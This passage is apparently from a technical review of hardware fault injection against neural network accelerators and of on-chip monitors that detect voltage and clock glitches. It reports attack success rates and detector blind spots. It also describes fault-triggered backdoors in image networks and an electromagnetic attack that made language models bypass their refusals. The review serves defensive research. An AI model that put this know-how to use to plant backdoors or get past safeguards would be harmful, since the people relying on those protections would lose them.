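In *Neighbors From Hell*, Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020) attacked an accelerator through its supply voltage and found no loss of accuracy at its normal speed of 540 MHz, the highest that the design software rated as safe. They ran MobileNet-V1, a small ImageNet network, in one part of a large Intel FPGA and placed power-wasting circuits in another, as a hostile customer on a shared FPGA might. The accelerator classified the same 50,000 images with these circuits off and with them on. Even under the strongest attack, the researchers could raise the clock speed by 18% before accuracy suffered.

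The attack did slow the chip down. In simple test circuits on the same FPGA, it caused timing violations at clock speeds that the software had rated as safe. The accelerator simply had more time to spare, and the published clock speeds allow a rough estimate of how much:

| Condition | Highest clock speed without loss of accuracy | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as safe | 540 MHz | 1.85 ns |
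| Strongest attack | about 637 MHz | 1.57 ns |
| No attack | about 700 MHz | 1.43 ns |

Without the attack, the accelerator needed 1.43 ns per cycle, which left 0.42 ns to spare. The attack used up about 0.14 ns of that spare time, or a third.

Some of this slack came from the design software, which had added a safety margin to the test circuits that averaged 13% of the slowest path's delay and ranged from 5% to 21%. The rest came from the network's tolerance of errors. At around 690 MHz, the final scores already differed from the correct ones, but accuracy stayed the same, as in the second row of the road sign table, where a score changes but the order does not.

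Someone who controls the clock can make a cycle shorter than the logic needs, however large the timing margin. An attacker who shares an FPGA can lower the voltage only as far as the power network allows, and must stop before the chip fails completely. When Boutros and colleagues switched on too many power-wasting circuits, the whole board crashed. This difference in strength between clock and voltage attacks probably explains most of the gap between the results of *Neighbors From Hell* and *Derailed*.

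The platform matters too. *DeepStrike* also attacked through a shared power supply and did reduce accuracy, but on a smaller board whose multiplier blocks had less timing slack. The good result on the Intel FPGA is therefore evidence that timing slack helps, but not that neural networks in general can tolerate voltage drops caused by a malicious user of the same board.

Boutros and colleagues used a new card and expect its timing slack to shrink as the transistors age. They also suggest using the slack to run the accelerator faster, with a few on-chip circuits that detect timing violations and help to set a safe speed. Running it faster would improve performance but remove some of the protection that kept the network accurate under attack.

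All these results come from FPGAs, but researchers have begun to test packaged neural processors. In *Glitching Edge AI*, Van Woudenberg and Velegalati describe voltage glitches on a commercial neural processor, a chip made for running networks on cameras, drones and similar devices. It ran an object detector, which marks the objects in a picture and gives each a confidence value. The detector missed real objects and reported ones that did not exist, while the device kept running.

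ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same work, mentions thousands of trials and false results with high confidence. Keysight's *Attacking AI with Fault Injection, Advancing FI with AI Assistance* (2026), a webinar announcement, identifies the detector as YOLOv5 and calls the findings preliminary. These announcements make it likely that packaged neural processors are vulnerable to voltage glitches, but none gives a success rate.

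### Random errors and aimed errors

Tests with random errors tend to make a network look safer than it is. *Faults That Fortify*, for example, lowered the supply voltage of an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor from 1.03 V to as little as 0.81 V without changing the clock speed. The researchers had to repeat a multiplication a billion times to see enough errors to study. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits rather than its order of magnitude. A trained network was almost exactly as accurate at the low voltage as at the normal one.

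In the *Lightning* attack on Nvidia GPUs, random faults also did little harm, but aimed faults reduced accuracy by 69.1% on average and produced the attacker's chosen label in 67.9% of attempts. Ordoñez and Yang note that this required complete knowledge of the model.

The two results are compatible. *Faults That Fortify* looked for the lowest voltage at which the system was still stable, which excludes the settings that cause the worst errors. *Lightning* deliberately went beyond stable operation and concentrated its faults on the most sensitive parts of the network. An engineer who undervolts a GPU to save energy will mostly see behaviour like that in *Faults That Fortify*, but this is little evidence of what an attacker could do with the same controls.

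Hyperdimensional classifiers, a lightweight alternative to neural networks, show the same contrast. They turn each input into a very long string of bits and choose the class whose stored string is most similar. Each bit carries only a tiny part of the information, so random errors do little damage. In a simulation in *VeSGA* (2026), flipping one bit in a thousand changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and flipping one in ten changed it by at most 1.4.

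*VeSGA* also tested a real FPGA board. Lowering the supply from 0.85 V to 0.65 V caused no errors at the normal clock speed of 187.5 MHz. The first errors appeared at 214 MHz, in the block that the design software had identified as the slowest, and they did not change the classification. Errors in the control logic were more harmful than errors in the arithmetic. This agrees with *Neighbors From Hell*, where the accelerator could no longer finish the 50,000 images once paths in its control logic began to fail. A network can tolerate a slightly wrong product, but it cannot compensate for a controller that fails to sequence the calculation correctly.

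Sapui and Tahoori (2026), in *HyFault*, aimed voltage faults at the step where such a classifier compares the strings, and caused targeted misclassification in up to about 89% of cases. Like argmax in a neural network, this step directly determines the output class. Sapui (2026), in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, calls the problem a "robustness mismatch", in which the method's tolerance of random errors hides its weakness against targeted ones.

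A test with random bit flips therefore cannot replace a monitor. The test measures how well the network tolerates random errors, but an attacker will look for the few places where an error changes the network's answer.

### Faults in systems that learn and act

A wrong number can do more harm in a system that learns from its own results. Slooff and colleagues tested Q-learning, in which a controller stores an estimated value for each possible action in each situation. The controller usually picks the action with the highest value, and it updates the values as it gains experience. One of their controllers ran on a real microcontroller and operated the traffic lights at a simulated crossing.

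The researchers glitched the supply voltage during the learning step until one infinite value appeared in the controller's table, and then stopped. The controller treated this value as the best possible outcome and used it to update other entries. The infinite value spread to only about 20 of the 512 entries, but these were the ones the controller used once the crossing was jammed. The accumulated waiting time rose from 133 seconds to about 19,500 seconds and did not recover during the test's 100 learning episodes.

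Finite errors did much less lasting harm than infinite or undefined values in a separate simulation. Slooff and colleagues inserted errors into the weights of a simple controller that had to cross a grid. Of 91 finite errors, 68 left its behaviour optimal, and it recovered from the other 23, usually within a few episodes. Of 39 values that were infinite or "not a number", which computers use for undefined results, 30 changed the controller's behaviour, and it failed to recover from 28 of those within 600 episodes. Two other versions of the controller recovered from finite errors less often, but infinite and undefined values were still the most harmful in both.

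How easily a glitch could change a single decision, without changing the stored values, differed between the two controllers. On the grid, where the controller had four actions, some voltage glitches forced the same action in nearly every attempt that did not crash the device. The traffic controller had only two actions. In a sweep of 4,520 glitches in each of two situations, none changed its choice and at least 99% crashed the device, which is still a problem at a crossing but would be noticed. Slooff and colleagues suggest that a choice between two actions needs only one comparison, so a glitch has less to disturb without halting the program.

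In a small neural network that chose the actions on the grid, voltage glitches produced a wrong action in roughly 0.4% to 3% of trials, depending on the search. These trials concentrated on settings that had already looked promising, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a random glitch would succeed.

Keeping three copies of the traffic controller's table and taking a majority vote corrected all 72 faults that occurred in 200 glitch attempts. The other 128 attempts halted the device. The glitches did not target the vote.

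### Backdoors that respond to a fault

The experiments so far started with an untampered model. Hommes and colleagues considered an attacker who can alter the model before the owner installs it, for instance by poisoning its training data. They built a backdoor into small image networks that made them choose class 7 whenever one particular value early in the calculation became unusually high. In normal use that value stayed low and the networks remained accurate. A fault on the finished device then raised the value.

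The researchers triggered the backdoor on a microcontroller with voltage glitches and, separately, with electromagnetic pulses. Voltage glitches produced the intended fault in 32.2% of attempts when the trigger was a pixel of the input, and in 99.9% to 100% when it was a value in a convolutional layer. Electromagnetic pulses produced it in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts. With either method, the backdoor worked in every test case once the fault had occurred.

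The same kind of fault, a change to a single byte, did not affect the accuracy of a normal network. ReLU, pooling and wide sums make errors fade in a network that learned to ignore small disturbances, but they don't protect the attacked network because it learned to react to one of those disturbances.

Inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor. Hommes and colleagues tried four established methods for finding backdoors. On handwritten digits, all four found the backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one found the backdoor triggered in the second convolutional layer. On small colour photographs, none found the second-layer backdoor. If a device's owner can't be sure where the model came from, a monitor should not ignore a glitch merely because it was too small to change the answer of a network without a backdoor.

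### Electromagnetic and simulated faults

Some of the best-known results on faults in neural networks come from methods other than voltage and clock glitches, such as electromagnetic pulses. A pulse induces voltages in a small area of the chip and can corrupt data in memory with little effect on the clock or main supply. These results show how networks respond to wrong numbers, but not how often voltage or clock glitches would produce the same errors.

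*The Weight of a Bit* used electromagnetic pulses to compare number formats in four image networks. With floating-point numbers, a single fault almost completely destroyed accuracy. With 8-bit integers, VGG-11 still labeled about 70% of the images correctly. This may be because flipping one exponent bit in a floating-point weight can multiply it by an enormous factor, while flipping a bit in an 8-bit integer changes it by at most 128 steps. The damage also depends on which bits the fault changes. The undervolted RTX 3090 used floating-point numbers too, but it kept its accuracy because nearly all its errors were outside the exponent.

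Bhasin, Jap and colleagues tested a packaged accelerator in *Practical Electromagnetic Fault Injection on Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. Hommes and colleagues report a 21% success rate for an electromagnetic experiment on this device, with misclassifications that the attackers could repeat.

No published experiment appears to have tested voltage or clock glitches on a large language model. In the closest physical test, *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic fault injection to make two language models of about one billion parameters comply with requests they would normally refuse. Other researchers have simulated faults in software. For example, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects errors into individual GPU instructions while a language model runs.

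It is hard to predict from image classifiers how a language model would respond to a glitch. Like image classifiers, language models contain wide sums that would dilute a small error, and they end by comparing scores, one for each possible next word or word fragment. But a language model uses the words it has already written to choose the next one, so one wrong word can influence everything that follows. Most language models in use are also far larger than the two models in *FATCAT* and run on data-centre hardware, for which there are no glitch measurements either.

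### How short a harmful glitch can be

InceptionV1 took 3.73 milliseconds to classify one image in *Derailed*. The glitch that reduced its accuracy to 20% lasted 4 nanoseconds:

4 ns / 3,730,000 ns ≈ 0.000001

The disturbance in *Derailed* took up about one millionth of the run. Liu and colleagues glitched a tenth of the computation cycles in their main test, a share about 100,000 times as large. A monitor that would easily detect their attack could still miss the one in *Derailed*.

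Suppose a monitor takes one instantaneous reading every microsecond. It would take about 3,730 readings while the network classified one image, but its chance of taking one during the 4 ns glitch would be only 0.4%. To be certain of a reading within the glitch, it would need one at least every 4 ns, or 250 million per second. Software that checks a voltage sensor from time to time has practically no chance. (A voltage dip may last longer than a clock glitch, because the supply needs time to recover, which would give a voltage monitor somewhat better odds.)

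Periodically testing the device with known images would not help, since the chip computes correctly again once the glitch is over. Monitoring only the last layer would detect the attack in *Derailed* but miss Liu and colleagues' attack on the convolutional layers and the backdoor triggers of Hommes and colleagues. The monitor has to be a circuit on the chip that checks every clock cycle while the network is running.

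## How do monitors detect a drop in supply voltage?

A monitor can detect a voltage drop by comparing the supply with a fixed voltage, or by measuring the delay of logic gates, which slow down when the voltage falls. Both methods work well on sustained drops. Drops of a few nanoseconds are harder to detect because a monitor may average them out or take no reading until they are over.

### Comparing the supply with a fixed voltage

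An analogue voltage detector compares the supply voltage with the output of a reference circuit, which stays almost constant when the supply changes. It does this with a comparator, an amplifier whose output shows which of two voltages is higher. Suppose the reference is 0.6 V and a pair of resistors scales the supply down to two-thirds. At the normal supply of 1.0 V, the scaled voltage is 0.67 V and the alarm stays off. When the supply falls below 0.9 V, the scaled voltage falls below 0.6 V and the comparator triggers the alarm.

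This detector works continuously and needs no clock. Its speed depends on its transistors and on the depth of the drop, because a comparator switches more slowly when its inputs are almost equal. Designers may also smooth the input so that ordinary noise does not cause alarms, but smoothing hides short dips. With a smoothing time constant of 100 ns, a 0.2 V dip lasting 4 ns lowers the smoothed voltage by only about 0.008 V.

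Many chips also have a built-in analogue-to-digital converter, which turns the voltage into a number that logic can compare with a limit. Moini, Deric and colleagues, in *Voltage Sensor Implementations for Remote Power Attacks on FPGAs*, put the precision of one such converter at about 1 mV, but they used it only for steady voltages because it takes readings too slowly. At about a million readings per second, it would almost always miss a dip as short as the glitch in *Derailed*. Zick, Srivastav and colleagues (2013), in *Sensing nanosecond-scale voltage attacks and natural transients in FPGAs*, found that heavy activity on an FPGA could make the voltage deviate by more than ten times what the specification allows. They judged an existing voltage sensor inadequate and designed one, based on gate delay, that takes readings 500 times as fast.

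Analogue detectors are also harder to move from one chip design to another. In *On-Chip Voltage and Temperature Digital Sensor for Security, Reliability, and Portability*, Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues point out that a new manufacturing process requires a complete redesign of an analogue sensor but only a recalibration of a digital one. Ebrahimabadi, Mehjabin and colleagues (2023) write in *DELFINES* that analogue sensors can also differ from chip to chip, which makes it hard to keep the same detection rate on all of them. Anik and colleagues add that analogue sensors raise more false alarms, but they cite their own group's earlier work for this, and two of them worked for Secure-IC, which sells security circuits.

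### Counting the cycles of a ring oscillator

A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The loop never settles, so its output keeps switching at a rate that depends on how fast the gates are. A counter records how many times the output rises in a fixed period. When the voltage falls, the gates slow down and the count falls.

Suppose one oscillation takes 1 ns and the counter runs for 100 ns, so the normal count is 100. A voltage drop that lengthens gate delays by 20% for the whole time lowers the count to 83. If the same drop lasts only 4 ns, the oscillator completes 3.3 cycles during the drop instead of 4, for a total of 99.3. The counter then shows 99 or 100, which it could also show without a drop, depending on where the oscillator was in its cycle when the count began.

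Counting for a shorter time does not help much. In an 8 ns window the normal count is 8, and the same dip lowers it by only two-thirds of a count. Moini and colleagues encountered this limit on two FPGA boards, where they read a ring oscillator and a delay-line monitor once every 8.3 ns. Both monitors detected a voltage drop that lasted 100 clock cycles. When a large group of flip-flops switched at a single clock edge, the delay-line monitor registered a small dip and the oscillator registered none, even after the researchers averaged 500 repetitions. A defender could not average this way, because an attack may happen only once.

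The oscillator has the advantage of needing little logic and no careful tuning. Some devices already contain several oscillators for identification, in a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF). Tiny manufacturing differences make oscillators of the same design run at slightly different speeds, so comparing them in pairs gives a string of bits particular to the chip.

Köylü, Garaffa and colleagues turned this circuit into a glitch detector in *Exploiting PUF Variation to Detect Fault Injection Attacks* (2022). When the circuit is used for identification, it compares its oscillators over many clock cycles, for example 100, to produce a stable output. The detector instead produces an output every cycle, which is less stable but more sensitive. It collects these outputs while the chip runs a task, takes a majority vote on each bit, and raises an alarm if the result differs from a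 stored reference.

The researchers tested it on an FPGA beside a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method:

| Disturbance | Settings that caused faults | How often the detector raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Steady undervolting | 2 | Every time at both |
| Voltage glitches | 10 | Every time at six, 50% and 60% at two, never at two |
| Clock glitches | 6 | Between 30% and 100% |

The average detection rate was about 70% for voltage glitches and slightly lower for clock glitches. These averages are not very reassuring, because two settings, both at the chip's normal supply voltage, never caused an alarm, and an attacker who finds one of them can keep using it.

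The paper reports no false alarms. However, the detector went off every time at 1.1 V, even though the encryption was correct and the authors count 1.1 V as within the chip's optimal range. They explain that they had set the reference only for 1.0 V. The detector is very small, using 53 look-up tables (the basic units of logic in an FPGA) against 2,506 for the encryption circuit and its interface, though software did the final comparison.

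In a neural network, the majority vote would miss short glitches. An encryption produced only four answers, so a glitch could easily affect enough of them to change the vote. A network that runs for milliseconds would produce many thousands, which would outvote the few that a short glitch disturbed. Köylü and colleagues suggest checking every answer separately, but their answers varied widely even without a glitch, so this would probably cause many false alarms. Ebrahimabadi and colleagues object that the method is also too slow, because measuring an oscillator's frequency takes more than one clock cycle.

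### Timing a signal along a delay line

A time-to-digital converter measures how far a signal travels down a delay line in a fixed time, often one clock cycle. A clock edge sends the signal into the line, which is a chain of identical stages (128, for example). At the next edge, a flip-flop at each stage records whether the signal has arrived. The reading is the number of stages the signal has passed.

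Suppose the signal passes 90 of the 128 stages at the normal voltage. If the gates take 14% longer, it passes 90 / 1.14 ≈ 78.9 stages, or 78 complete ones. This would trigger an alarm set for readings below 80. The table applies this calculation to the chip from the earlier example, with a 10 ns clock cycle, a threshold voltage of 0.4 V and an exponent of 1.3.

| Supply voltage | Extra gate delay | Stages passed, simple line | Stages passed, with uncounted delay |
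|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | None | 90 | 90 |
| 0.95 V | 6% | 84 | 66 |
| 0.9 V | 14% | 78 | 40 |
| 0.8 V | 36% | 66 | 0 |

A monitor with a simple line raises an alarm just below 0.91 V. This is about 0.1 V above the example chip's timing limit of 0.8 V.

The last column shows a common way to make the converter more sensitive. The signal first passes through a delay, here 7.75 ns at the normal voltage, that does not count towards the reading, and then through much faster stages of 0.025 ns each. When the voltage drops, the uncounted delay grows too, leaving less time for the signal to pass through the counted stages. But at 0.8 V the signal never reaches them, so the monitor can no longer measure how deep the drop is. Moini and colleagues therefore added adjustable delays to their 256-stage converter to keep its normal reading near 128.

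A converter also averages the voltage, but over a much shorter time than an oscillator that counts for 100 ns. If the supply dips to 0.9 V for 4 ns of the 10 ns cycle, the reading falls from 90 to 85 on the simple line and from 90 to 70 on the more sensitive one. A converter also measures in finer steps. Moini and colleagues estimate that a signal takes about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to raise a converter's reading by one, and about 1 ns to raise an oscillator's count by one.

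The clock limits the converter's speed, because it delivers one reading per cycle, and the logic then needs time to count the stages and compare the result. In Moini, Kansagara and colleagues, in *Fault Recovery from Multi-Tenant FPGA Voltage Attacks* (2023), a 128-stage converter protected an adder in an RSA encryption circuit while power-wasting circuits on the same FPGA pulled the voltage down. It raised the alarm within two clock cycles, or about 15 ns. (In this design the reading rises when the voltage falls, so the alarm goes off above a limit, in this case 68.)

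To cover the delay, the circuit held every result for two cycles. After an alarm, it discarded the held results and recalculated them, and no wrong result got out. The protection added 6% to the circuit's logic and increased the time for an encryption from 57 to 72 milliseconds, even without an attack.

This converter sends out a signal at each rising edge of a 200 MHz clock and records the signal's position 0.75 ns later, so it measures the voltage during only 15% of each 5 ns cycle. It could miss a dip shorter than about 4 ns, although the supply's slow recovery would often make a real dip last longer.

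*HEED* (Nabhan, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested a converter of 128 inverters beside an AES circuit on an FPGA. The attacks were electromagnetic pulses, which can lower the voltage locally and disturb the clock, so the results do not directly apply to glitches on the supply line. Of 13,431 pulses, 144 caused faults in the encryption, and the monitor detected all 144 within about three clock cycles. With so few faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. The monitor also reacted to more than 10,000 pulses that caused no fault, which the researchers count as early warnings because an attack was under way.

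One monitor compares each reading with the previous one and raises an alarm if they differ by more than two stages. Heating the chip from 20 to 125 °C lowered the reading from about 105 to about 95, but too slowly to raise an alarm. The monitor would also miss an equally slow drop in voltage.

A converter's reading depends on the length of the clock cycle as well as the voltage, so converters can also react to clock glitches. Replica circuits, which are delay lines tuned to fail just before the critical path does, can react to them too.

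### Separating voltage from temperature and age

Gate delay depends on temperature as well as voltage. In simulations by Anik and colleagues, a delay line gave the same reading at 1.0 V and 85 °C as at 1.2 V and 105 °C. They therefore used two delay lines, one with a supply 0.2 V lower than the other. Voltage and temperature affect the two lines differently, so both can be calculated from the pair of readings. A small neural network did this using readings from nine clock cycles, 774 bits in all.

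In a circuit simulation of a 45-nanometre process, the paper found average errors of 0.014 V and 3.9 °C over a range from 0.65 to 1.4 V and from −10 to 150 °C. Testing on each of the 16 simulated pairs in turn gave an average voltage error of 0.02 V. The researchers did not simulate any glitches, so there is no detection or false alarm rate. The design looks more useful for measuring slow changes than for catching short dips, because it needs nine cycles of readings before the neural network can start calculating.

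Ageing also changes a monitor's readings. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged an FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its normal voltage, and measured it at 25 °C between periods of ageing. A ring oscillator's frequency fell by 2.6%, from 202.3 to 197 MHz. A time-to-digital converter's reading fell by 44%, from 58 stages to 32, and more than three-quarters of that fall came in the first 100 hours. An uncounted delay ahead of the converter's stages would magnify the effect of ageing, as it does the effect of a voltage drop, but the experiment does not show how much of the difference between the two sensors this explains.

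An alarm set at 50 stages when this converter's chip was new would eventually have gone off constantly. Temperature is hard to correct for with a single formula. When Cetin and colleagues heated an FPGA with 79 converters on it, some converters slowed down and others sped up. Ageing also affects built-in analogue sensors. After 36 hours, the one on the aged chip returned only zeros as its temperature reading, and no alarm went off.

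| Design | What it measures | Response time | Area | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator with reference | Supply voltage | Continuous, but slower with smoothing | Custom analogue circuit | Adjustment for each chip, redesign for each process |
| Built-in analogue-to-digital converter | Supply voltage | About 1,000 ns per reading | Already on the chip | Alarm limits |
| Ring oscillator | Average gate speed | One counting window | A few gates and a counter | None to notice a drop, some to convert it into volts |
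| Identification circuit (Köylü and colleagues) | Differences between oscillators | After the task ends | 53 look-up tables | Stored reference, renewed as the chip ages |
| Time-to-digital converter | Gate delay within one clock cycle | Two to three cycles in tests | Typically 128 stages and flip-flops | Placement, delay and alarm limit |
| Two delay lines with a neural network (Anik and colleagues) | Voltage and temperature | More than nine cycles | Two lines of 52 gates, plus the neural network | Training on simulated sensors |

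For short dips, the time-to-digital converter has the best evidence behind it, but it also needs the most careful calibration.

### Monitors beside a running neural network

Only one published experiment appears to have used voltage monitors to detect faults in a neural network accelerator while it was running. In *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) placed delay-based monitors beside accelerators on two FPGA boards. The accelerators ran three small image networks with 1-bit weights. The researchers created faults by flipping some of the weights or forcing the outputs of some units to stay at 0 or 1, rather than by using glitches.

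This method detects a fault by its effect on the supply voltage, whereas in a voltage glitch the change in voltage causes the fault. A fault changes how many gates switch during the calculation, which slightly changes the chip's normal voltage fluctuations. The detector divides the readings from one inference into windows, adds up each window, compares the sums with limits learned from examples, and takes a weighted vote.

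The detector found more than 99% of the faults in most cases, with no false alarms, when it could judge from several inferences. It needed the repeated inferences to achieve this. In an example from the paper, a detector that catches 95% of faults in a single inference also raises a false alarm in 36% of normal ones. If it has to flag nine of eleven inferences before it raises the alarm, the false alarm rate falls below 1%. Combining inferences works for a damaged weight because the damage affects every image until someone repairs it. A glitch may affect only one image, so the 99% figure does not apply to glitches.

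A glitch deep enough to cause timing violations should disturb the voltage much more than a flipped weight does, so it may be easier to detect. But no one appears to have published a test of this with a voltage monitor beside a running accelerator. Boutros and colleagues used circuits that detect timing violations on the FPGA they attacked, but they used them to measure the FPGA's safety margin rather than to protect the accelerator.

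The results from encryption circuits are a poor guide to false alarms in a neural network, which runs for far longer. The AES circuit in *HEED* finished in 11 clock cycles, and each test recorded 21 cycles. Nabhan and colleagues counted 17 false alarms in 1,650 tests with electrical noise and temperature changes, or about one in every 2,000 cycles. At the same clock speed of 50 MHz, InceptionV1's 3.73-millisecond run in *Derailed* would take about 187,000 cycles, so the monitor would raise about 90 false alarms per image at that rate. The real number might be far lower because the noise in those tests was deliberate, but an accelerator also creates its own noise as it moves from layer to layer.

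### Why shared FPGAs need monitoring at run time

Cloud providers that let several customers share an FPGA could try to keep out power-wasting circuits by inspecting every design before loading it. *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier) describes such checks as the main defence of FPGA cloud services, but warns that attackers can invent circuits that the checks do not recognise. *LoopBreaker* (Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues, 2021) adds that inspection may force customers to reveal trade secrets in their designs. *PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a design can pass the standard checks and still cause faults in a neighbouring circuit, and calls for monitoring at run time.

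A monitor measures the voltage drop itself, so it does not need to identify the harmful design. Moini and colleagues note that a network of monitors can also help locate the source of the drop on the chip. The recovery experiment with the RSA circuit shows that a monitor on the same FPGA can react before wrong results spread, at least for a single adder.

Inspecting customers' designs can interfere with monitoring. Amazon's earlier F1 service rejected any customer design in which it found a ring oscillator, because ring oscillators are among the simplest power-wasting circuits. A customer who wanted one as a protective monitor would have had to use a delay line instead or rely on the provider's monitors.

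## How do monitors detect a tampered clock?

A clock glitch can make a chip compute a wrong number while the supply voltage stays steady, so a monitor that only compares voltages will not detect it. Clock monitors check whether each clock cycle or half-cycle has the right length. Most measure that length with a delay line, so they can also detect voltage glitches.

### Four classes of clock glitch

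In each cycle, a clock signal is high for a while and then low. He and colleagues, who built a clock monitor at Rice University, divide the ways of disturbing this pattern into four classes. The table shows an example of each for a clock that normally rises every 10 ns. (The duty cycle is the share of each cycle during which the clock is high.)

| Class | What changes | Rising edges (ns) | Cycle lengths (ns) |
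|---|---|---|---|
| No glitch | Nothing | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Added pulse | A short pulse interrupts a high or low phase | 0, 6, 10, 20, 30 | 6, 4, 10, 10 |
| Skipped cycle | A high or low phase disappears | 0, 20, 30 | 20, 10 |
| Changed duty cycle | One edge moves, later edges stay in place | 0, 7, 20, 30 | 7, 13, 10 |
| Shifted phase | One edge moves, all later edges move with it | 0, 7, 17, 27 | 7, 10, 10 |

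The example chip from the earlier sections needs 7.5 ns per cycle at its normal voltage, so the cycles of 4, 6 and 7 ns would all violate the setup condition. A skipped cycle gives the logic more time than usual, but it can still do harm if it affects only part of the chip, because multipliers that miss a clock edge keep their old values while neighbouring circuits move on to the next ones.

He and colleagues count twelve basic types of clock glitch, distinguishing rising edges from falling ones and early edges from late ones. Not all are dangerous, because if only a falling edge moves, the time between rising edges stays the same and ordinary flip-flops still store the right values. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single basic glitch may not cause a fault, but they argue that real attacks combine the basic types, so a monitor that detects all twelve should also detect the combinations.

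### How a replica circuit detects a short cycle

A replica circuit sends a test signal through the chip in every clock cycle and checks whether it arrives in time. Askeland and colleagues describe a common design in which a flip-flop switches its output between 0 and 1 at each rising clock edge. The new value travels along two paths, one almost direct and the other through a long chain of gates. A comparison gate outputs 0 if the two paths deliver the same value and 1 if they differ, and another flip-flop stores that output at the next rising edge.

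In a normal cycle, the new value reaches the end of both paths before the clock rises again, so the ends match and the flip-flop stores a 0. If the clock rises too early, the end of the long path still has the value from the previous cycle. The two ends then differ, and the flip-flop stores a 1, which is the alarm.

The same thing happens if the clock is on time but a voltage drop slows the gates in the long path. The circuit only tests whether a signal can get through that path within one clock cycle, the same limit the real calculation has to meet. It does not measure the voltage or the clock separately.

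Suppose the replica on the example chip needs 8 ns at the normal 1.0 V, half a nanosecond more than the critical path, so that it fails first. With the exponent of 1.3 from the earlier tables, it would respond like this:

| Disturbance | Time available | Critical path needs | Replica needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ns | 7.5 ns | 8.0 ns | No alarm, no fault |
| Cycle cut to 7.8 ns | 7.8 ns | 7.5 ns | 8.0 ns | Alarm, no fault |
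| Cycle cut to 6 ns | 6 ns | 7.5 ns | 8.0 ns | Alarm and fault |
| Voltage drop to 0.83 V | 10 ns | 9.5 ns | 10.1 ns | Alarm, no fault |
| Skipped cycle | 20 ns | 7.5 ns | 8.0 ns | No alarm |
| Voltage raised to 1.2 V, cycle cut to 7 ns | 7 ns | 6.3 ns | 6.7 ns | No alarm, no fault |

The replica gives an early warning when the voltage falls to 0.83 V, about 0.03 V before the critical path fails. It cannot detect a skipped cycle, because a long cycle gives the test signal plenty of time. (Some carefully timed short pulses also escape it, as Askeland and colleagues showed.)

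MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, recommends adjustable replica circuits or Razor flip-flops against voltage and clock glitches. A Razor flip-flop checks whether its input is still changing just after the clock edge, which would mean the data arrived late. He et al. object that Razor can't detect skipped cycles or phase shifts. To catch large clock glitches, it would also have to keep checking for a long time after each edge, and designers would need to add gates to slow every fast path leading to the flip-flop.

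### Intel's Tunable Replica Circuit

Replica circuits are already in mass-produced computers. Intel introduced its Tunable Replica Circuit with the 12th generation of its Core processors. Intel's research laboratory originally developed the circuit to track voltage dips, temperature and ageing so that it could improve speed and energy efficiency.

The circuit protects the Converged Security and Management Engine, a small separate processor in the chipset on which the computer's other security functions depend, and does not monitor the main processor. When the alarm goes off, this engine resets and the rest of the chip keeps running. The circuit therefore does not directly protect a neural network running on the main processor or a graphics card. To protect one, designers would have to put a replica circuit on the accelerator's own power supply and clock, and calibrate it there.

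In *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection*, Nemiroff and Tokunaga (2022) explain that Intel chose this design over analogue sensors because the company already had experience with it, and because it is small, is easy to move to new manufacturing processes, and reacts to clock, voltage, temperature and electromagnetic disturbances. They concede that analogue sensors are more precise and can detect a change in voltage or clock independently. A replica does not react if voltage and clock frequency rise together, as in the last row of the table. He et al. consider this harmless, because logic that speeds up along with the clock still finishes in time.

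The long path's delay is difficult to calibrate because a path that is too slow will set off the alarm during ordinary voltage dips from the chip's own workload, while one that is too fast will miss real glitches. The right setting also differs from chip to chip.

Intel first determines the voltage at which the protected circuits fail at a given clock speed, and uses this value for the whole product line. Then, on every chip in production, factory equipment reads the replica's delay setting at the normal voltage and calculates the setting for the failure voltage:

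stored setting = setting at normal voltage − constant

The constant comes from measurements of how the delay changes with voltage. If it were 12, a chip measured at 100 would get a setting of 88, and a faster chip measured at 104 would get 92. The equipment writes the setting permanently into the chip.

Nemiroff and Tokunaga checked the calibration by applying voltage drops of various depths and lengths to sample chips. Small drops had no effect, and large ones crashed the chip. An attacker would aim for the range in between, where the chip keeps running but may compute a wrong value, so the alarm has to go off in that range for every glitch length.

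The first batch of chips failed this test because its setting of 84 was too low, so the circuit missed some glitches. Raising the setting to 92 widened the range of voltage drops the circuit detected, but raising it further to 96 brought no meaningful gain. Intel had assumed too low a failure voltage. After it corrected this value and calibrated new chips, the circuit detected attacks at all glitch lengths and raised no false alarms.

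Intel then hired Riscure, a security testing company, to attack several of the finished chips with clock, voltage and electromagnetic glitches. None of the attacks succeeded, and Riscure reported that the circuit had detected every glitch that took effect. This is encouraging, but Nemiroff and Tokunaga do not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a miss rate. Intel (2026) still lists the circuit among its platform security features.

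### A delay line that follows the clock

The monitor that He and colleagues developed at Rice University needs no factory calibration because it adjusts itself to the clock. It measures how long the clock stays high. When the clock rises, the edge enters a delay line with a minimum mark and a maximum mark. When the clock falls, flip-flops record which marks the edge has passed. The edge should have passed the minimum mark but not the maximum one.

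At 250 MHz, for example, a clock cycle lasts 4 ns and the clock normally stays high for 2 ns. If the monitor tolerates a deviation of 0.4 ns either way, the minimum and maximum marks are at 1.6 and 2.4 ns. The alarm triggers if the high phase lasts 1.5 ns, because the edge has not reached the minimum mark, or 2.5 ns, because the edge has passed the maximum mark. The range between the marks, called the acceptance window, must be wide enough for the small irregularities of a normal clock.

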